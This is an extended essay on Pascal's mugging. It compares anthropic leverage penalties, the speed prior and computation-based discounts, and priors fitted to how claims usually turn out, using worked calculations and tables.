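The self-sampler keeps the money. The chance of being the one pivotal person among a googol is one in a googol, which exactly cancels the payoff. This leaves the large world's prior of 10⁻²⁰ divided by the one-in-a-million frequency of false offers. The result would be the same if the large world held 3↑↑↑3 people.

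The self-indicator pays the mugger, because the large world has 10⁹⁰ times as many people as the small one. This outweighs the large world's low prior and makes the listener almost certain of living there. The pivotal position therefore loses its penalty relative to positions in the small world. The only remaining reason to refuse is that 10⁹⁴ people in the large world hear false offers and only one hears a true one. Dividing a googol lives by 10⁹⁴ hearers leaves a million expected lives each. In general, the expected payoff is one life divided by the fraction of people who hear false offers, so the self-indicator will pay whenever such offers are rare enough.

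Yudkowsky also writes that almost everyone who ever believes they can help 3↑↑↑3 people will be hallucinating. He expects Boltzmann brains, minds assembled by random motions of matter, to outnumber people who really have such power.

A mugger can try to remove the deluded people from his story. One commenter in 2007 has him promise that all his victims will know they are victims. Another, in 2013, imagines simulated beings with tags floating before their eyes that show them where they are. If such a story is true, a listener who sees no tag must be the pivotal person. With no false offers in the large world, the self-indicator in the example gives the offer a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ and expects to save 10⁷⁶ lives. The self-sampler's answer hardly changes, because the lack of a tag is strong evidence for the small world, where nobody has one, over the large world, where nearly everyone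 does.

Self-indication has a more basic problem when there are infinitely many possible worlds. It multiplies each world's prior by its population. Under a complexity penalty, populations can grow much faster than priors shrink, so the weights sum to infinity and the agent cannot turn them into probabilities.

Neal's own rule, full non-indexical conditioning, limits this growth. It weights each hypothesis by how probable it makes the existence of somebody with exactly one's own memories. While that probability is small, doubling the population roughly doubles it, as under self-indication. The probability can never exceed one, so enlarging a world that almost certainly contains such a person adds almost no weight. This limit prevents the infinite sum. But if a world is so large that many people share the listener's memories, the rule alone does not determine how likely the listener is to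 be the pivotal one.

### The doomsday argument

Anyone who uses self-sampling to penalise leverage also has to address the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed. About 100 billion people have lived so far. A randomly chosen human has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if 200 billion people will ever live, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance if 200 trillion will. Our early place in history therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. If the two totals started out equally probable, the larger ends up with a probability of about 0.1%.

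Self-indication cancels this effect exactly. It favors the larger total by a factor of a thousand, because that total contains a thousand times as many people, and the evidence of an early birth then lowers the odds by the same factor.

The doomsday argument and the leverage penalty are closely related, because people who live early in a long history can affect everyone who comes later. If few people can be early, few can have that much influence. Within days of Hanson's suggestion, a commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* remarked that anyone using Solomonoff's prior with this adjustment would have to accept Carter's doomsday argument. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view except self-indication must accept the doomsday argument, along with some even stranger conclusions. If that is right, anyone who penalizes large worlds by 1/N relative to small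 ones must also accept doomsday reasoning.

That consequence may be acceptable. A factor of 1,000 is only about ten bits, and ordinary evidence about the risks of extinction could outweigh it. The calculation for a future that fills the galaxies needs its own section. Self-indication also has a counterintuitive consequence, which philosophers illustrate with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them they don't need to run the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times more probable.

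Self-sampling behaves most strangely when the number of people depends on the agent's own choice. One commenter objects to Hanson's argument on the grounds that the 3↑↑↑↑3 people do not exist, and that there are only the population of Earth and one lord of the Matrix. Suppose the lord will create N happy people if he gets his five dollars, and nobody otherwise. If the agent pays, it will be one of a few early people in an enormous population, which self-sampling makes improbable. An agent that has firmly decided to pay should therefore expect something to stop it, perhaps a dropped wallet or a heart attack, even though the unborn people cannot cause either. Self-indication does not have this consequence. The mugger in Yudkowsky's later version avoids the problem by offering to save people who already exist.

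### Sharing a hypothesis's weight among its observers

The penalty can also be part of the prior from the start. Each hypothesis receives a total weight, which is divided among the observers it contains, so the more observers it has, the less weight each one gets.

*Pascal's Muggle* describes a reality in which such a prior would match actual frequencies. Yudkowsky starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematically possible universe exists. Each universe has some amount of what Yudkowsky calls "magical reality fluid", a name he made silly to mark a subject that confuses him. A universe whose shortest program has k bits gets 2⁻ᵏ of this fluid, divided equally among its causal nodes, so if it has N nodes, each gets 2⁻ᵏ/N. Yudkowsky observes that quantum mechanics may do something similar, since it divides a fixed total of probability among the branches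 of the wave function.

Several readers objected that an untestable multiverse cannot tell anyone which prior to use. Another commenter answered that the multiverse was meant only to show that the complexity penalty and the leverage penalty are compatible. The two penalties have separate origins and might have contradicted each other, but Yudkowsky had described a reality in which both hold. He agreed that showing this compatibility was his main point, though the construction still felt unnatural to him. His model therefore shows that the combined prior is consistent, but it does not show that the prior is true.

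One commenter works out what follows from dividing weight equally among nodes. If a program of k bits runs for t steps, each step receives a weight of 2⁻ᵏ/t. If n of the steps belong to observers with a particular person's evidence, the hypothesis gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵏ × n/t. Only the density of such observers matters, so a universe gains no weight from being large, and the presumptuous philosopher's argument fails. But universes packed with simulated minds get much more weight than mostly empty ones. A mind that takes more steps to run also counts for more, which the commenter finds counterintuitive.

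Wei Dai and Hal Finney are associated with another version, UDASSA, which combines a universal distribution with an "absolute self-selection assumption". It uses one program to generate a universe and a second to pick out an observer within it. The observer's weight is the sum of 2^(−k − q) over all such pairs of programs, where k and q are their lengths in bits. There are fewer than N programs shorter than log₂ N bits, so picking out a typical one of N observers takes about log₂ N bits and reduces the weight by a factor of about N. One commenter therefore suggests that the leverage penalty resembles a complexity penalty for describing one's own location.

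The resemblance is only approximate, because some observers are much easier to find than others. In a world with one controller and 3↑↑↑3 dependents, a short program might locate the controller by searching for whoever affects the most people. The search could take an immense time, but this prior depends only on the program's length. Locating the controller might then take a few hundred bits, whereas locating a typical dependent would take about log₂(3↑↑↑3). UDASSA can therefore fail to penalise the people with the most leverage, because their leverage makes them easy to find.

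In the comments under *Pascal's Mugging*, Wei Dai suggested that people's welfare should count in proportion to the same kind of weight. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then make his own life more valuable by building a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him. Wei Dai replied that the arrow would help to locate everyone nearby almost as much, so it would make little difference to choices among those people. But this reply does not cover the choice facing the mugger's listener, who has to compare one conspicuous person with a multitude somewhere else.

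Wei Dai also warned against using the weight twice. If the only observer in one universe has twice the weight of the only observer in another, an agent might count the first universe as twice as probable and its observer's welfare as twice as important. The first universe would then matter four times as much as the second instead of twice as much.

### Pigs, paperclips and a very long life

All these versions depend on who or what counts as part of the population. Soon after Hanson's comment, Vassar suggested that the mugger might threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. If the population excludes pigs, the listener has no reason to be surprised at not being one, and the penalty disappears. Another commenter said the solution fails unless ethics and anthropic reasoning use the same measure.

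It would be easy to add pigs to the class, since they have experiences, but harder to add paperclips. A mugger could offer 3↑↑↑3 paperclips to an agent that values nothing else and is the only one of its kind. There need not be any other observers, so a penalty based on the number of observers does not apply.

The best reply uses Yudkowsky's causal nodes. Paperclips are physical objects that other events affect, so 3↑↑↑3 paperclips involve at least 3↑↑↑3 nodes. A randomly selected node then has only a tiny chance of being the one that controls the others. The reply works formally, but it requires the agent to reason as if it might have been a paperclip, even though paperclips cannot reason about where they are.

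This choice also penalises every universe in which most matter is inert, including the one we seem to inhabit. Suppose one node in 10³⁰ belongs to an observer's mind in a universe like ours, and one in 1,000 in a universe packed with simulations. If the observers in both have the same experiences, sharing the weight equally among nodes favours the universe with simulations by a factor of 10²⁷, or about 90 bits. Someone who wants the penalty to cover paperclips must accept this advantage or show that the universe with simulations is at least 90 bits more complex.

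A payoff can also be concentrated in one person. A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a madman who has invented an immortality drug and a spaceship that repairs itself. He threatens to strap his listener into the ship for 3↑↑↑3 years of suffering unless he gets five dollars. The scenario has only one victim, so counting people gives no penalty.

The commenter was questioning Yudkowsky's answer to an earlier, simpler threat of a vast number of years of pain. Yudkowsky had written that such a threat may involve few people, but that causal nodes still have to produce every moment of those centuries of life. The same answer would cover the spaceship. Another commenter counts moments of experience. If the threat is true, nearly all the moments in the universe belong to the later part of this one life, so the listener is very unlikely to find themselves at the beginning. This is the doomsday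 argument applied to a single life. A third commenter doubts that it carries over, because a person's later self remembers the earlier one but not the reverse. Memory does let the listener know that they are at the beginning, much as the missing tag did in the earlier story. A self-sampler will count that knowledge against the long life, but there is no reason to do so unless one thinks of one's own future moments as alternatives to the present one.

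Another commenter replies that a ship that lasts 3↑↑↑3 years must have a yearly chance of failure of about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less, and thinks the prior for such reliability is also about 1/3↑↑↑3. That seems reasonable for a machine made of ordinary parts, but it is less convincing if the mugger comes from a universe where nothing ever wears out, because a failure rate of exactly zero takes very few bits to specify.

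The same arguments apply when a payoff is vast because of the intensity of an experience rather than the number of people. A commenter in 2007 proposed a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and suggested that in such a universe one should expect to be a figment inside that mind. Counting nodes gives a similar result if a mind needs physical parts in proportion to how much its experience matters, but it would not penalise a small mind that could have experiences of unlimited importance.

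### Bystanders who hear the same offer

One commenter asks whether people who overhear the mugger may believe him, since they have no leverage themselves. If so, some of them might step forward to help, until others realised that anyone who intervened would at once have to divide the probability by 3↑↑↑3. It would be absurd for the truth of the mugger's story to depend on who was holding the five dollars.

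The best reply is that the penalty applies to a place in the world, which everyone on the street shares. Suppose 100 people overhear every offer in the earlier example, true or false. Each of the three weights then increases a hundredfold, and a bystander who reasons by self-sampling assigns the offer a probability of 10⁻¹¹⁴ of being true, just as the listener does. A bystander at the one true offer is almost as unusual as the person who receives it.

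Another commenter illustrates this with a lottery on a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people. An official asks the winner, Catherine, for her identity card. As a prank, one person in every 3↑↑3 is impersonating a lottery official that day and running off with people's cards. There is one real official but 3↑↑↑3 divided by 3↑↑3 pranksters. Even if the prize is worth 3↑↑3 times as much as the card, Catherine should keep the card. The people near her should reach the same conclusion, because they must also compare the number of officials with the number of pranksters.

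The penalty need not apply to people in other positions. Suppose the mugger was honest and the person in the alley paid him. Later, a historian among the googol people he saved reads about it. Her position is not rare in the large world, so self-sampling does not require her to divide the record's probability by a googol before believing it. She and the person in the alley can reasonably assign very different probabilities to the same event, because she knows that she is one of the people who were saved.

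## Charging hypotheses for the computation they need

The complexity penalty does not depend on how long a program runs. A second way to build a prior against vast payoffs is to penalize each hypothesis for its running time as well. If simulating a life takes at least one step, this penalty grows with the number of lives at stake. This approach also avoids having to decide who belongs to the population, since simulating paperclips takes steps too.

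### Schmidhuber's speed prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the speed prior in 2002, building on his earlier report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior, which can give a high probability to data that would take an extremely long time to produce. Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) assumes that a machine computes everything we observe, and argues that such a machine probably has limited resources. He therefore postulates that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps is at most about 1/t.

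In the earlier report, Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe as efficiently as possible, in phases. In phase i, the programmer runs every program of length l ≤ i bits for 2^(i − l) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber assigns it half the probability. Someone living in one of these universes doesn't know which phase is under way, but should expect an early one.

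Coin tosses can generate the same prior. The procedure starts with an empty program and a time limit of one step. Whenever the computation exceeds its limit, a coin is tossed; heads doubles the limit and tails stops the computation. Whenever the machine needs another bit of program, a coin toss chooses the bit and the limit is halved. The speed prior of a string is the probability that the output begins with that string.

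For a particular program of l bits to come up, l tosses must give the right bits, which has a probability of 2⁻ˡ. If the program takes t steps, the limit must also reach t in spite of l halvings. That takes about l + log₂ t heads, with a probability of 2⁻ˡ/t. The program therefore contributes about 2⁻²ˡ/t, so its length counts twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that this formula is right up to a constant factor and propose a variant in which length counts once:

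2⁻ˡ / t.

The probability of a string is the sum of this weight over all the programs that print it. In bits, a program's total is l + log₂ t, so a million steps add about 20 bits and every further doubling adds one more. The smallest total among the programs that print a string is the string's Levin complexity, which Leonid Levin defined in the 1984 paper *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*. Levin showed that trying programs in order of this total is the fastest way to solve any search problem, up to a constant factor.

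The variant satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate. If no program can print a string within t steps, every program that prints it has a weight below 2⁻ˡ/t. The terms 2⁻ˡ add up to at most one, so all such strings have a combined weight of at most 1/t.

### Prediction and computing cost

Filan and colleagues show that discounting slow programs does little harm to learning when the truth is reasonably fast to compute. Suppose a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n symbols of a sequence. Under the complexity penalty alone, the probabilities that the agent gives to symbols that don't occur add up to at most about 693, the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. After a million symbols, the program has run for 10¹² steps, which adds 40 bits to the penalty and raises the limit to about 721. In general, if the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial time), the number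 of errors grows at most in proportion to log n. Solomonoff's predictor does better because its limit does not grow with n.

Both speed priors have this guarantee for sequences without randomness. For random processes whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, the variant's expected loss over n predictions exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most a multiple of √(n log n). Filan and colleagues could not prove a comparable result for Schmidhuber's original prior, and suspect that none holds. Reproducing n coin tosses takes a program of about n bits, and the original prior penalizes each bit twice.

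Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both can be computed to any desired accuracy, though this takes an enormous amount of time. That time is at most exponential in the length of the string for Schmidhuber's version, and at most doubly exponential for the variant. Neither is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a fast program could compute its predictions and always print the symbol with the lower predicted probability. The predictions would then be wrong at every step of a sequence on which they are guaranteed to make few errors, which is a contradiction.

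### A promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives

Suppose every life in a hypothesis takes at least one charged step. A hypothesis with N lives at stake then has t ≥ N, so its payoff times its weight is at most N × 2⁻ˡ/N = 2⁻ˡ. These products add up to at most one, so the expected payoff converges. Like the combined prior, this one falls outside de Blanc's theorems because it has no computable lower bound.

To decide whether to pay the mugger, the agent has to compare his story with the ordinary explanation that he is lying. Let the ordinary explanation take l₀ bits and t₀ steps. The odds that he is honest are at most 2^−(l − l₀) × t₀/N, and multiplying by N gives an expected payoff of at most

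2^−(l − l₀) × t₀ lives.

The result no longer depends on N, so the mugger gains nothing by promising 3↑↑↑3 lives instead of a googol. But the computation needed to simulate the ordinary world now helps him, because the agent already accepts an explanation that needs t₀ steps.

t₀ could be very large. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* cites a physical limit of 10⁵¹ operations per second for each kilogram of matter. If a simulation of the observable universe has to match this limit for about 10⁵³ kilograms over 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, t₀ is about 4 × 10¹²¹. If the honest story takes 400 bits more than the ordinary one, its odds are divided by about 10¹²⁰. At one step per life, the bound on the expected payoff is still about 16 lives, enough to justify paying five dollars. A more realistic figure might be 10²⁵ steps per life, or 4 × 10¹⁵ a second for 80 years, which lowers the bound to about 10⁻²⁴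 of a life. With the same number of steps per life but only 300 extra bits, the bound would be about two million lives, and the agent could end up paying.

The speed prior therefore makes the size of the promise irrelevant, but it does not guarantee that the agent will refuse. With these figures, the mugger's story must be at least 320 bits longer than the ordinary one to bring the expected payoff down to about one life. An agent can refuse more easily if it has an explanation of its experience that needs less computation.

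### Payoffs that escape the charge

The calculation depends on penalizing the computation of every life. An agent may instead measure value by a signal that takes little computation to produce. If its utility is the number of saved lives shown on a screen, a short program can print "3↑↑↑3" in a few steps, so the time penalty is only a few bits while the payoff is 3↑↑↑3. The agent pays, and its expected utility diverges, as it does under the complexity penalty.

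Requiring the screen to show the number in full doesn't help. A googolplex has about a googol digits, so printing it divides the probability by about a googol, but the payoff is still a googolplex. For the penalty to keep up with the payoff, the screen would have to show a separate mark for each life. This matters for Schmidhuber's AIS agent, which replaces Solomonoff's prior in AIXI with the speed prior and maximises rewards that arrive as part of its input. If those rewards have no upper limit and arrive as ordinary numerals, penalising computation time does not protect the agent from vast payoffs.

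Vast consequences can also come after the agent's last observation. Filan and colleagues use t for the time a program takes to print the observed string, so any steps after that don't count. A program could simulate the street and the mugger, print everything the agent will ever see, and only then simulate 3↑↑↑3 lives whose fate depended on the five dollars. If this program is 400 bits longer than the ordinary explanation, the expected payoff is about 10⁻¹²⁰ × 3↑↑↑3 lives, so the agent pays the mugger.

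Schmidhuber's physical speculations avoid this gap because his string is the history of the whole universe, including its future. He concludes that the chance of our universe lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most about 2⁻ⁿ, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. A future a thousand times as long as the past then has a probability of at most about one in a thousand, much as in the doomsday argument, and an infinite future has a probability of zero.

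What counts as a step also matters. Schmidhuber suggests that the universe may be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together. In t updates, an influence can spread through about t³ cells. If each update of the whole grid counted as one step, N lives would need only about the cube root of N steps, and dividing the probability by t would leave an expected payoff that still grew with N. So each cell's update has to count as a separate step, as it would on a machine that works on one cell at a time.

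### A chance of failure at every step

A related proposal supposes that each step of a computation has a small fixed chance, 1/R, of making the whole computation fail. A program of l bits that takes t steps then has a weight of

2⁻ˡ × (1 − 1/R)ᵗ,

which is close to 2⁻ˡ × e^(−t/R) when R is large. Programs much shorter in running time than R pay almost nothing, while those that run much longer become exponentially improbable. The table takes R to be 10¹²⁵.

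| Running time in steps | Penalty from dividing by t | Penalty from the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 83 bits | Almost none |
| 4 × 10¹²¹ | 404 bits | 0.0006 bits |
| 10¹²⁷ | 422 bits | 144 bits |
| 10¹³⁰ | 432 bits | 144,000 bits |
| A googolplex | 3.3 googol bits | About 10^(googol − 125) bits |

This rule makes the expected payoff from a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives negligible, but a mugger can do better by promising less. If each life takes one step, N × e^(−N/R) is largest when N equals R, where it is about 0.37 × R. At 10²⁵ steps per life, his best offer is 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and his story must be about 331 bits longer than the ordinary one to bring the expected payoff down to one life. Dividing by t required about 320 bits. The two figures are close because R must be larger than the running time of ordinary physics, or the discount would penalize ordinary physics too.

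The failure discount has the advantage that it can cover consequences after the agent's last observation, since the machine must keep running to produce them. It still fails if value depends on a signal that takes little computation to produce. With a fixed R, it is also nearly impossible to convince the agent that anything beyond a certain size exists, so the proposal lets R rise with evidence that computations keep running successfully.

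Once R is uncertain, though, the two methods largely agree. Suppose an agent considers every failure chance u per step between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that t steps all succeed, (1 − u)ᵗ, then averages exactly 1/(t + 1), which is nearly the same as the speed prior's division by t. If the agent learns that T steps have succeeded, its probability that t more will succeed is (T + 1)/(T + t + 1). This is a possible justification for the speed prior that doesn't require a Great Programmer, although an agent need not consider all failure rates equally likely.

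### The painted sky

Yudkowsky raised the main objection in *Pascal's Mugging*, five years after Schmidhuber's paper. A coarse simulation of one human mind takes exponentially less computation than real quantum physics, so someone who penalises computation might have to conclude that they are living in such a simulation. They might also have to conclude that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a machine could compute that with less memory.

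The size of this bias depends on how the required computation grows. Suppose first that it is proportional to mass. Simulating only the solar system's 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and faking the rest would take about 5 × 10²² times less computation than simulating all 10⁵³ kilograms of the observable universe, a bias of only about 75 bits. Replacing the whole universe with one mind that takes 10²⁵ steps to simulate would give a bias of about 320 bits, equivalent to 40 characters of text.

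Ordinary evidence could easily overcome biases of this size. If the physics of real stars predicts the colour of each star one bit better than a painted sky does, 75 independent stars are enough. A painted-sky program could match those predictions with more rules, but the rules would make it longer. A program that simulates only a mind has the same problem, because it must include the mind and a way to supply it with consistent experiences. Physical laws that let minds develop may well be more than 320 bits shorter. Both programs must also account for chance details, but doing so may add about the same length to each.

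A more troublesome painter uses the real laws of physics and calculates each galaxy only when somebody looks at it. It makes the same predictions as a full simulation, so only its program length counts against it. The extra code must detect when someone is looking and keep the results consistent, and it seems unlikely to fit in fewer than 75 bits, which is less than ten characters. But this reply works only if the painter reduces the computation by a fixed factor. Filan and colleagues prove that when one program's running time grows faster than another's, the slower program's share of the probability eventually vanishes, even if both fit the data perfectly. If a full simulation needs ever more computation relative to a painted one, the painted one will eventually be more probable.

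Quantum mechanics makes the objection much stronger. Representing n interacting two-state particles on an ordinary computer generally takes about 2ⁿ numbers, so each extra particle doubles the computation and adds another bit to the penalty. A drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules. For the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms of the observable universe, the penalty could be around 10⁸⁰ bits. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a century of sensory data could provide at most about 3 × 10²⁶ bits. An agent that penalized full quantum physics this heavily would be a Pascal's Muggle about the physics of ordinary matter.

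Schmidhuber accepts this kind of consequence and treats it as a prediction. *The New AI* predicts that large-scale quantum computing will not work well, because it would need exponentially growing resources. It also predicts that apparent randomness, such as the timing of a neutron's decay, comes from a fast generator that physicists have not yet discovered. Anyone who adopts the speed prior to refuse muggers therefore also takes on a substantial theory of physics.

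Counting steps on a quantum computer, which can simulate many quantum systems efficiently, would avoid most of the quantum penalty. The agent would then have to decide how to count lives in different branches of the quantum state. If lives counted fully in each of the 2ⁿ branches that n particles can produce, adding a few particles would increase the payoff by a much larger factor than the running time. Weighting lives by the probability of their branch would prevent this.

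Even where the bias is small, it may affect what an agent expects from science. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares several priors by how much further an agent using each one expects to compress its data after a period without progress. The speed prior is the most "conservative", and an agent using it in effect treats the best compression found so far as final. That fits badly with Schmidhuber's hope that physicists will keep looking for a short program behind apparent noise.

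### Time limits and the choice of a prior

Much recent work limits running time instead of lowering a hypothesis's probability each time its running time doubles. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys predictors based on a time-bounded universal distribution, the distribution of outputs when a universal machine runs a random program for at most t steps. It reports that such prediction would be efficient if an efficient algorithm could distinguish strings with short, fast programs from strings with no short program, however slow. Common assumptions in cryptography imply that the general problem is intractable.

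A limit on computation does not penalize the hypothesis that galaxies are real if the limit is high enough to include it, because programs within the limit are not penalized for using more computation. But the limit permanently rules out every slower program. The variant by Filan and colleagues needs no limit set in advance and still gives slower programs some probability.

Remaining uncertain about the limit brings the large numbers back. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a program can encode a time limit together with the algorithm it limits, so the limited prior is one hypothesis within a universal prior. The universal prior therefore can't predict much worse than the limited one, because its only disadvantage is the bits needed to specify the limit. But a limit of 3↑↑↑3 steps takes very few bits to specify, so an agent that weights possible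 limits by their complexity gives far too much probability to enormous ones.

It is harder to tell whether any of these priors is true than whether it predicts well. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that there is no universal prior, and describes the established Bayesian view that inductive inference has only a conditional justification. In an online exchange, *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance*, one participant considers the suggestion that experience might favour a prior that gives quick programs more weight. The participant objects that any such judgement would depend on an earlier prior, but allows that someone could run five or six priors side by side and see which needed the fewest major revisions.

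If nature itself is computationally bounded, that would justify limiting computation. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) starts from the extended Church–Turing thesis, the belief that efficient computation can reproduce natural processes. It presents a single algorithm that learns to classify data from any unknown process that a computer can sample within a given polynomial time. The class of candidate rules must be simple enough to learn from independent examples, and one fixed rule from the class must determine the correct labels. The number of extra errors depends on the length of the shortest fast program for the process.

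Their result gives a reason to favour efficient explanations, but not specifically the one that needs the least computation. A universe full of galaxies is acceptable if the computation it needs stays within the polynomial limit. But the limit applies to the process that generates the learner's data, so a process could stay within it even if 3↑↑↑3 lives depend on the choice the learner makes after the last data point.

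## Priors fitted to how claims usually turn out

The leverage penalty and the speed prior depend on theories about how many people a world contains or how a machine computes it. Most people who refuse the mugger rely instead on experience, because they have seen extravagant promises come to nothing before. A prior can also be based on that experience.

Baumann (2009) gave a reply of this kind to Bostrom's dialogue in the same issue of the journal *Analysis*. The paper, *Counting on numbers*, describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In a second version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is more than 1. This is the same game, because m × 1/n is more than 1 whenever m is larger than n. Bostrom's Pascal goes first when he states one probability for every promise the mugger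 might make. Baumann thinks the probability should depend on how much the mugger promises.

The online post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the promised amount is irrelevant once the mugger claims to have magic. If the same magic can produce ten happy days or ten quadrillion, Pascal only has to judge whether the mugger has it. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how honest and dishonest people choose the amounts they promise.

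### What a large number costs a liar

Suppose people make 1,000 promises of repayment, 900 of them honest. Honest promises become ten times rarer with each extra zero, because fewer people have larger sums. Liars make the other 100 promises and spread them evenly over ten amounts from $10 to $10 billion, because they can promise a large sum as easily as a small one.

| Promised repayment | Honest promises | Lying promises | Chance of repayment | Expected repayment |
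|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 810 | 10 | 99% | $9.88 |
| $100 | 81 | 10 | 89% | $89 |
| $1,000 | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | $448 |
| $10,000 | 0.81 | 10 | 7.5% | $749 |
| $1 million | 0.0081 | 10 | 0.08% | $809 |

For large promises, the chance of repayment falls in proportion as the amount rises, so the expected repayment levels off at about $810. In practice, large promises may be even less credible than this, because a liar who expects his victim to multiply amounts by probabilities, or who has to outbid rival muggers, will favour large numbers.

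This penalty arises because honest people have limited money, and magic removes that limit. The likelihood ratio for hearing the amount N is the chance that an honest magician would name it, divided by the chance that a liar would. The liar's chance can't exceed one. So if one honest magician in 2⁵⁰ would offer exactly 3↑↑↑3 lives, the amount counts against the mugger by at most 50 bits. Hiller and Hasan also count the request for a wallet against him, but its effect is limited too. If a being with superpowers is a billion times less likely than an ordinary man to ask for a wallet, the request adds about 30 bits, however much he promises.

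The objection to Baumann therefore holds for claims of magic. The penalty grows in proportion to N only if beings who can deliver N lives become rarer in the same proportion, and broken promises of cash are little evidence that they do.

Experience alone also can't justify probabilities low enough to offset the largest payoffs. Laplace's rule of succession treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand, and after n failures in a row it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each of the 100 billion people who have ever lived had heard a million extravagant promises, and every promise had failed, the rule would still give the next one a chance of about 10⁻¹⁷. That is close to the probability Bostrom's Pascal gave, and it is far too high to offset a payoff of a googolplex. Any lower probability has to come from an assumption about how the probabilities continue beyond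 the cases anyone has seen.

### Choosing a rule in advance

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries his own rule, which puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then says his boss has assured him that whenever he offers x days, 2ˣ others like him are silently promising the same. The total promised now grows much faster than Pascal's probability falls, and the expected value no longer converges. Pascal can put 2ˣ in his formula too, but the mugger complains that Pascal is choosing formulas to suit his conclusion. Pascal admits that he has no independent idea of what the formula should be.

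Pascal's formula depends on the number of days one man names. If it had depended on everything Pascal stood to gain by handing over his wallet, the silent muggers would not have forced him to change it, though he would still have needed a reason for choosing the formula.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that a mugger can succeed by raising his offer if the probability falls more slowly than the promised payoff grows, and by splitting the offer if the probability falls faster. Suppose the agent gives an offer of N lives a 1/N² chance of being honest. An offer of a million lives for $20 then has an expected value of a millionth of a life. But the mugger can instead make 2,000 offers of 500 lives for a penny each. Each is worth 1/500 of a life, so the agent expects to save four lives for the same $20.

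Gwern concludes that the probability should fall in proportion to the promise. However, a 1/N rule fails the test because each of the 2,000 penny offers would be worth one expected life, which is the weakness that Yudkowsky's penny offer exposed. Gwern's argument works only if the probability falls with the number of lives promised per dollar, so that the agent values every offer at some fixed multiple of its price. The credibility of a story about magic would then depend on what the storyteller charged. A simpler answer to splitting is to treat all 2,000 offers as one hypothesis, since they depend on the same man's honesty. The agent can then use a rule steeper than 1/N, which it needs anyway to keep its expected payoff finite.

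Gwern's agent can also learn. If it values offers at 1.1 times their price, it will accept some muggings, but each broken promise lowers the multiple until it falls below 1 and the agent refuses, so its losses are finite. This protects Bostrom's Pascal, whose mugger promises to return the next day, but not someone who pays to save people in another universe, because they never see that promise fail.

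### Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell applies a similar idea to estimates of how much good an action does. He criticises donors who rank charities by rough calculations without asking how reliable the calculations are. He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is probably better, although its average is lower.

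A beer-rating site handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer's real ones, each set at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, the first restaurant would score about 3.97 and the second about 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which matters less as real reviews accumulate.

For charities and muggers, Karnofsky uses normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units one likes. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' theorem then gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over the square of its standard deviation. The weights are 1 and 1/X², so the adjusted value is

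(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²).

The adjusted value is highest when X is 1, where it is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 when X is 2, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100. A mugger's promise of 3↑↑↑3 units therefore has an adjusted value of almost zero, and a smaller promise would have a higher one. Karnofsky contrasts this with the reasoning that a 0.01% chance of X must be worth at least 0.0001 × X. He thinks a 99.99% allowance for error sounds cautious but is far too small.

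The formula also discounts good evidence. If the error is only a tenth of the estimate X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²/100), which peaks at 5 when X is 10. An action measured at 1,000 units, give or take 100, has an adjusted value of only 0.1, because the normal prior makes a true value near 1,000 even less probable than an error of ten standard deviations.

### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a prior is the probability it gives to extreme values. A normal prior has a very thin tail. The table shows how many bits of evidence it takes to offset the prior probability of an effect of at least N. For the normal prior, N is measured in standard deviations. For the log-normal prior, the natural logarithm of the effect has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

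| Effect of at least N | 1/N | Log-normal prior | Normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits | 77 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 19 bits | 7,200 bits |
| 1 million | 20 bits | 143 bits | 720 billion bits |
| A googol | 332 bits | 38,000 bits | 7 × 10¹⁹⁹ bits |

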